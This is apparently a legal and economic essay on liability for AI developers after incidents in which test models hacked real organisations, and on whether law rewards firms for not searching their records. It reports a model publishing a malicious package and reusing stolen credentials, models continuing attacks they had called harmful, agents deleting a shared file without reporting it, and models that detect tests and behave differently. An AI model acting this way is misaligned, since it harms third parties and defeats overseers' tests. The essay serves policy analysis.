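Even Opus 5.5's result may not show how it behaves in ordinary use. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its transcripts, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. The newer models may behave better because Anthropic improved their training, or because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about which explanation is right. GPT-6 Astra's high score, by contrast, could exaggerate what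 it would do to real people, because in 89% of its transcripts it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

The Institute's tests of models before release support the same conclusion. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a recent model often suspects it is being tested. Hiding the test may be difficult, since UK AISI says an agent it had isolated earlier in the year worked out the Institute's name and the identity of one of its staff.

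Studying a model's internal workings can help, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one such measurement. Awareness of being tested appeared to influence a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The paper criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how this awareness changes behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody knows how far to adjust the results.

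Courts have already dealt with products that detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and made its diesel cars run more cleanly during them. The company's intention to deceive was central to that scandal, but a model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone at the developer intending it.

Evaluators can't rely on asking a model what it would do. In the reconstruction, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the agent's notes to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With enough of this evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 pieces. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in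 three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked despite evidence that led them to call the attack harmful when asked. A developer that relied mainly on a model's answers about right and wrong would therefore have weak evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

### Comparing one model with another

Test results can be more useful for comparing models than for predicting exactly how often one will fail. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent, asked to free up space on a shared system, deleted a large file that another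 team was still using and didn't report it.

The models cheated at very different rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, but not the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

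In an American design-defect case, a claimant could use such figures to argue that a safer design was possible. Google would struggle to argue that frequent cheating is unavoidable when its own newer model cheats about an eighth as often. It could reply that the newer model costs more to run, or that nobody knew how to build it when Gemini 3.8 Flash came out. The court would also need to see the scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Since some models detect tests better than others, part of the difference in cheating rates may reflect how well each model detected this one.

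### What a test result proves about foreseeability

A bad test result is strong evidence that this kind of behaviour was foreseeable from then on, at least to anyone who had seen the result. The July attacks surprised the Institute, but by September it was checking for the same behaviour before a model's release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Institute had turned off the model's filters, so OpenAI could argue that the filters make the released version safe, but it could no longer say that nobody expected such attacks.

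If the malicious code had got through in July and damaged somebody's computer, both the Institute and Anthropic might have faced legal claims. The Institute chose to allow open internet access after several warnings. Anthropic trained the model, but could have argued that it supplied it to expert testers who were supposed to contain it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Scientific American that the field needs stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. On the evidence so far, the claim against the Institute would be easier to make. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) accepts that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and a model's clean record would not excuse leaving one open.

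A court can also use a measured failure rate as the probability in Learned Hand's formula. Suppose a developer finds that its agent destroys a stranger's data in one task out of 10,000, at an average loss of $2,000. Over a million tasks, it should expect 100 such losses, totalling $200,000. The developer would be careless to leave out a $50,000 safeguard that would prevent nearly all of them, but might not be if the safeguard cost $1 million. The calculation becomes less reliable the more the test tasks differ from what customers ask the agent to do.

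A clean result proves less, though it is useful evidence that the developer took care, particularly if the number of tests was in proportion to the number of users. It doesn't make the harm unforeseeable, because other people's published results can show that the danger exists. Nor does it mean the probability in Hand's formula is zero. A developer that releases an agent to a million people after 122 clean runs has not ruled out a fault that would affect thousands of them.

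The difference matters most for Europe's development-risk defence. A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs would probably have shown up in 30,000 runs, which would have cost about $1 million. In a negligence case, a court could ask whether that was a reasonable amount to spend. The European defence depends on whether scientific knowledge made the discovery possible, and a developer can't easily deny that when it only had to repeat an existing test. The same argument would cover much rarer faults, although a judge might hesitate to call a fault discoverable if finding it would have cost $1 billion. No number of runs would have revealed the imagined balance disorder, because a simulated user can't get dizzy.

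## Anthropic's search of its own test records: does a ban reward not looking?

The UK AI Security Institute learned what its agents were doing because a security alarm went off. Anthropic had no such alarm when its models broke into outside organisations' systems, as early as January 2026. It had transcripts of every break-in but didn't search them until July, after which it told the victims and the public. Developers deciding whether to do the same have to consider what courts and regulators will do with the results, and some will choose not to search if the law punishes firms for what they find.

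### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

Anthropic started searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 hacking tests in which Claude, its family of models, could have reached the internet. It stopped all such tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July.

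The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and carried on after recognising the company was real. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems. In the third incident, an unreleased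 research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic had not noticed the incidents either, as Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* points out, although the earliest dated from April.

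A quick check would probably have missed them too. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including even one. The full search missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts. It found the set in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

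The second investigation also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe everything it attacked was simulated. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, and added that it had described milder forms of both in reports on earlier models.

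Because Anthropic investigated further, the September account is much more useful than the July one to anyone suing the company. In July the trouble looked like a configuration mistake that was partly another firm's fault. By September Anthropic had acknowledged that it knew, before these tests went wrong, that its models could be reckless, which helps to show that the harm was foreseeable.

American evidence law only partly protects a company in this position. A federal rule generally keeps later repairs out of evidence so that defendants won't put off making them, but many federal courts apply it only to the repair, not to the investigation that led to it.

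### What followed for the two companies

On 3 August, four days after Anthropic's report, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They did not write jointly to Anthropic. In their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, they told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and warned of sanctions if it did not. The categories include everything about OpenAI's internal review of the July break-in, any earlier break-ins by its models, and any employee's complaint or recommendation about safer testing. The attorneys general also told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers, and to stop testing its models' ability to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it would run the tests responsibly.

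A preservation letter only stops a company from destroying documents. Three weeks later, Alabama demanded the documents themselves, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state is investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's consumer-protection laws.

OpenAI kept searching, and by 30 September it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. California subpoenaed the company at about the same time, as part of an investigation it had opened earlier that month. The investigation led to the state's lawsuit in November.

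Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* reports that Anthropic disclosed more incidents on 9 October, many involving government websites. In one, Claude had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, sent subpoenas to both companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing.

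Nobody appears to have sued Anthropic over the break-ins it found, whereas OpenAI faces at least two suits over Hugging Face. Anthropic's search was not the main reason for the difference. Hugging Face had discovered its intruder and gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI could not have kept that break-in quiet for long. Anthropic probably could have, because two of its victims didn't know they had been attacked until it told them. By telling them, it gave them the facts they would need to sue. It is uncertain how strong their claims would be, and Anthropic has itself warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

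### When a firm gains by not testing

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). He considered someone who can pay to find out how dangerous an activity is before choosing precautions. If they must pay for all the harm they cause, they will buy the information whenever they expect it to save them more in precautions and damages than it costs. Under a negligence rule, their choice depends on whether courts also ask if they should have investigated.

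The decision can be reduced to a simple condition. A firm that cares only about money tests its product if

c + p(r + F) < p × q × L

Here c is the cost of testing, p is the chance that the product has a fault, r is the cost of repairing it, and F is the penalty for having found it. q is the chance that someone traces the harm to the firm, and L is what the firm would then pay. The condition assumes that the test always finds any fault, that the repair prevents all the harm, and that an unrepaired fault always causes harm.

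Suppose that testing costs $1 million, the chance of a fault is 10%, and a repair costs $5 million. If a fault goes unrepaired, victims trace the harm to the firm 20% of the time, and the firm then pays $100 million. With no penalty for finding a fault, testing costs the firm $1.5 million on average and not testing costs $2 million, so it tests. A $20 million penalty raises the average cost of testing to $3.5 million, so the firm stops testing. It will keep testing only if the penalty is no more than $5 million.

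If the compensation matches the harm, skipping the test costs society $10 million on average, compared with $1.5 million for testing and repairing. The penalty meant to protect the public has made people worse off.

The table gives the firm's average costs, in millions of dollars, under these rules and three others.

| Situation | Cost of testing | Cost of not testing | Does the firm test? |
|---|---|---|---|
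| No penalty for finding the fault | 1.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Penalty of 20 for finding it | 3.5 | 2 | No |
| No penalty, but only a firm that knew of the fault pays compensation | 1.5 | 0 | No |
| No penalty, but the firm has only 50 in assets | 1.5 | 1 | No |
| Penalty of 20, but victims trace the harm 40% of the time | 3.5 | 4 | Yes |

The third row shows most clearly how a law can reward ignorance. If a firm pays only when it knew of the fault, it pays nothing for an untested product, so even a very cheap test wastes money. Laws that require knowledge or recklessness come close to this. A negligence rule gives the firm more reason to test because a court can hold that a reasonable firm would have done so. In this example, the firm will test if it expects courts to rule that way more than three-quarters of the time.

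The firm with few assets doesn't test because bankruptcy limits what it can lose, as in Ramakrishnan's example of the $200 billion catastrophe.

For large AI developers, the cost of looking is fairly small. OpenAI used about 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips to search more than 7 billion logs. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) puts the cost of that computing at between $4 million and $15 million. A developer's decision to search therefore depends more on the penalty, the chance that victims will find out anyway, and how likely it thinks a fault is. With no penalty, the firm in the example tests only if it puts the chance of a fault above about 7%. OpenAI's disclosure gave every other developer a reason to raise its own estimate of that chance, which may be part of why Anthropic searched in July and not in May.

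A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell identified a further difficulty in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). If firms must disclose what they learn about their products, customers get more of the information that firms have. But firms that can withhold bad findings have more reason to investigate, so they learn more. Either effect can be larger, and the same is true under negligence. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because the firm pays for the harm whatever it has disclosed.

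This matters for the reporting laws in California and New York, and for a newer federal demand, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't found. In October, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair helps to lead, announced that AI companies must report and remedy incidents immediately, according to Curi.

### Lending discrimination and the privilege for self-tests

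American lending law shows what can happen when a legislature bans an effect regardless of intent and then tries to encourage firms to look for it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and some other characteristics. For decades regulators also applied it to *disparate impact*, where a policy treats everybody alike but harms one group more than others.

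Suppose a bank refuses all mortgages below $100,000 because small loans earn little, and this excludes far more Black applicants than white ones. Even if its managers had never thought about race, the bank would have to show a legitimate business need for the policy. It would still lose if another policy could reasonably meet that need with less effect on Black applicants.

A bank that studied its own lending could therefore produce evidence that would be used against it. In 1996 Congress responded by creating a privilege for *self-tests*. If a lender runs a qualifying test, regulators and rejected applicants can't obtain the results or use them to prove discrimination. In return, the lender must take appropriate corrective action when a test shows that it has probably broken the law. It must address the cause and, where appropriate, provide a remedy to the people it turned away.

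The privilege is narrow. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, it covers only tests that create information the lender couldn't get from its existing loan files. A bank can send in pairs of actors, one Black and one white, with matching finances, and keep the results private, but it gets no privilege for a statistical analysis of 50,000 past applications, which might reveal much more. A lender also loses the privilege if it voluntarily tells the public or a regulator what it found.

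An exact copy of this rule for AI would not have protected Anthropic's search, because Anthropic was reading records it already had and it published the results. The rule might have covered Anthropic's later experiments, which recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, but only until it published those too. An AI version would have to protect searches of existing records, and keep protecting them after the results are disclosed, since much of the reason to search is to warn other people.

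Lenders seem to have made little use of the privilege, and courts have rarely had to interpret it. Many lenders instead have their lawyers commission statistical reviews, hoping that the ordinary protection for legal advice will cover the reviews. But large mortgage lenders did review their own lending, often routinely. Federal law requires them to report each applicant's race and the outcome of each application, so an examiner could run much the same analysis, which means that q in the condition above was high. The examiner's ability to check probably encouraged testing more than the privilege did.

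The ban has since weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the effects test from Regulation B, and it adopted the change in 2026. The privilege is still in force because Congress put it in the statute, which the Bureau can't repeal. It also remains useful for detecting intentional discrimination, which is still illegal and which paired actors can reveal quite well. But lenders have less reason to look for unintended effects if they are less worried about being penalized for them.

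Some lenders still face claims over the effects of their lending. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over an automated lending model that the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The state also complained that Earnest hadn't tested its models for such effects, so a firm that expects the same complaint can't protect itself by not testing.

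### What companies and pilots report when the penalty falls

Environmental regulators have more experience with the problem. Oregon passed the first state privilege for companies' environmental audits in 1993. Many other states then created a similar privilege, gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they reported, or did both. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disliked the privileges because they hid evidence, so it offered lower fines instead.

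Under the EPA's policy, a company that discovers a violation through regular audits can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though it may still have to pay back whatever it gained by breaking the law. It must report the violation within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. It must also find and report the violation before a regulator or another outsider would probably have found it. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious actual harm.

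Anthropic would probably meet that last condition, since its victims had noticed nothing, but OpenAI would not, because Hugging Face detected the break-in first.

Research on these schemes is mixed. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed manufacturers and found little sign that the state laws had led to more audits. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies reported under the EPA's policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself. Many of the reported violations concerned paperwork. Companies may have had few serious violations to report, or they may have reported only the minor ones.

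Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if they had immunity for what they reported. Leniency therefore seems to work better when a firm expects that it may be inspected anyway. Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance, though they may have been planning to improve before they reported anything.

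Aviation has a longer record. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA jet misunderstood what an air traffic control clearance allowed and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake, and United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The government then created a confidential reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots didn't trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences.

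A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million of these reports, and it removes the names before sharing them. They can't be used to work out how common an error is, because nobody knows how many pilots didn't report it. But they can reveal a danger before it kills anyone, as the United crew's experience could have. AI developers have less reason than pilots to take part in such a scheme, because a pilot is aboard the aircraft that might crash.

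### A duty to test

If firms won't look for faults voluntarily, a legislature can require them to, as the EU already does for the most capable models. In the worked example, a firm facing a $20 million penalty for finding a fault would save $1.5 million on average by not testing. An expected fine above that amount would change its decision. If regulators caught one in three firms that skipped the test, the fine would have to exceed $4.5 million.

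The FTC already imposes a similar duty on advertisers, who need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A company that advertised its test environments as sealed would have to check them first, but it could avoid the duty by not making the claim.

The objection to a duty to test is that a regulator can easily see whether a firm ran a test but not whether the test was any good. Anthropic's first search was a serious effort and still missed an incident. A firm that hoped to find nothing could read a few thousand transcripts, write a tidy report and satisfy most inspectors. A regulator could make this harder by hiding a few invented break-ins among the records and checking whether the firm's reviewers found them.

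### A safe harbour for prompt reporting

A safe harbour shields a firm from some penalties if it meets conditions such as testing, reporting quickly and repairing what it finds. In the example, the firm would start testing again if a safe harbour cut the penalty for finding the fault from $20 million to below $5 million.

A safe harbour risks becoming immunity. Suppose the law also excuses the firm from paying compensation once it has reported a fault, and doesn't require a repair. The firm can then spend $1 million on testing, report the fault and leave it unrepaired, which is cheaper than either repairing it or not testing. The regulator receives plenty of reports, but people suffer as much harm as before.

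Something similar happened at Southwest Airlines. In March 2007 the airline told the FAA that it had flown 46 jets without required inspections for cracks in the fuselage. It reported this under a programme that waives fines for voluntary disclosure. But it didn't ground the jets at once, and an FAA supervisor let them keep flying. They made more than 1,400 further flights before the airline had inspected them all. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million.

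A safe harbour for AI developers should therefore reduce fines but leave victims' claims for compensation intact, and it should end if the firm doesn't fix the problem. The disclosure deadline also needs a sensible starting point. The EPA's 21 days begin when any employee has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred. If the alert that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June had counted as reasonable grounds, the deadline would have been 18 July, three days before the company disclosed the problem publicly. If the deadline started only when senior managers understood the problem, a company would have a reason to keep them uninformed.

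### Heavier penalties for concealment

Most people would punish a firm more severely for hiding a problem than for having one, and prosecutors sometimes do. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime. Hackers had stolen data on about 57 million people, and Uber paid them $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements.

Penalties for concealment can make firms more honest about the faults they know of, but can also discourage them from testing for faults. In the worked example, a firm that can repair a fault quietly will avoid the $20 million penalty, so it will test, repair and say nothing. If the legislature then raises the penalty for concealment so high that the firm would have to report any fault it found, testing will again cost $3.5 million on average, so the firm will stop testing and the fault will stay in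 the product. Penalties for concealment therefore need to be combined with either a low penalty for faults that firms report honestly or an enforceable duty to test.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to avoid bad news. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for at least eight weeks, whereas METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and to employees, who may share confidential information.

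But the developer chose to grant that access and can also refuse it. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the agreement a day after the Financial Times revealed that the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings. A law could give approved evaluators a right of access, but a model might escape from any additional organisation that runs dangerous tests. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in environments that an outside partner had built, and the Institute later had an incident of its own.

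### Whistleblower protection

Employees often know about a problem before any regulator does. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. Duball reports that one of them had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research during the review of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information and broke its policies. They dispute this, and the public can't easily judge who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

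California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company. The law does not include private evaluators such as METR among these recipients. Adding them would help, but companies could fairly object that an employee might then hand over trade secrets or details of unrepaired security flaws and call it a safety report. A legislature could limit the protection to reports made to evaluators that meet security standards and have a duty of confidentiality.

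Whistleblowers also have to know about an incident before they can report it. Before 23 July, an Anthropic employee who wanted to warn the authorities about the PyPI attack would first have had to find one transcript among 141,006. A company that fears whistleblowers can keep such discoveries rare by letting fewer people see the transcripts, or by never asking anyone to read them.
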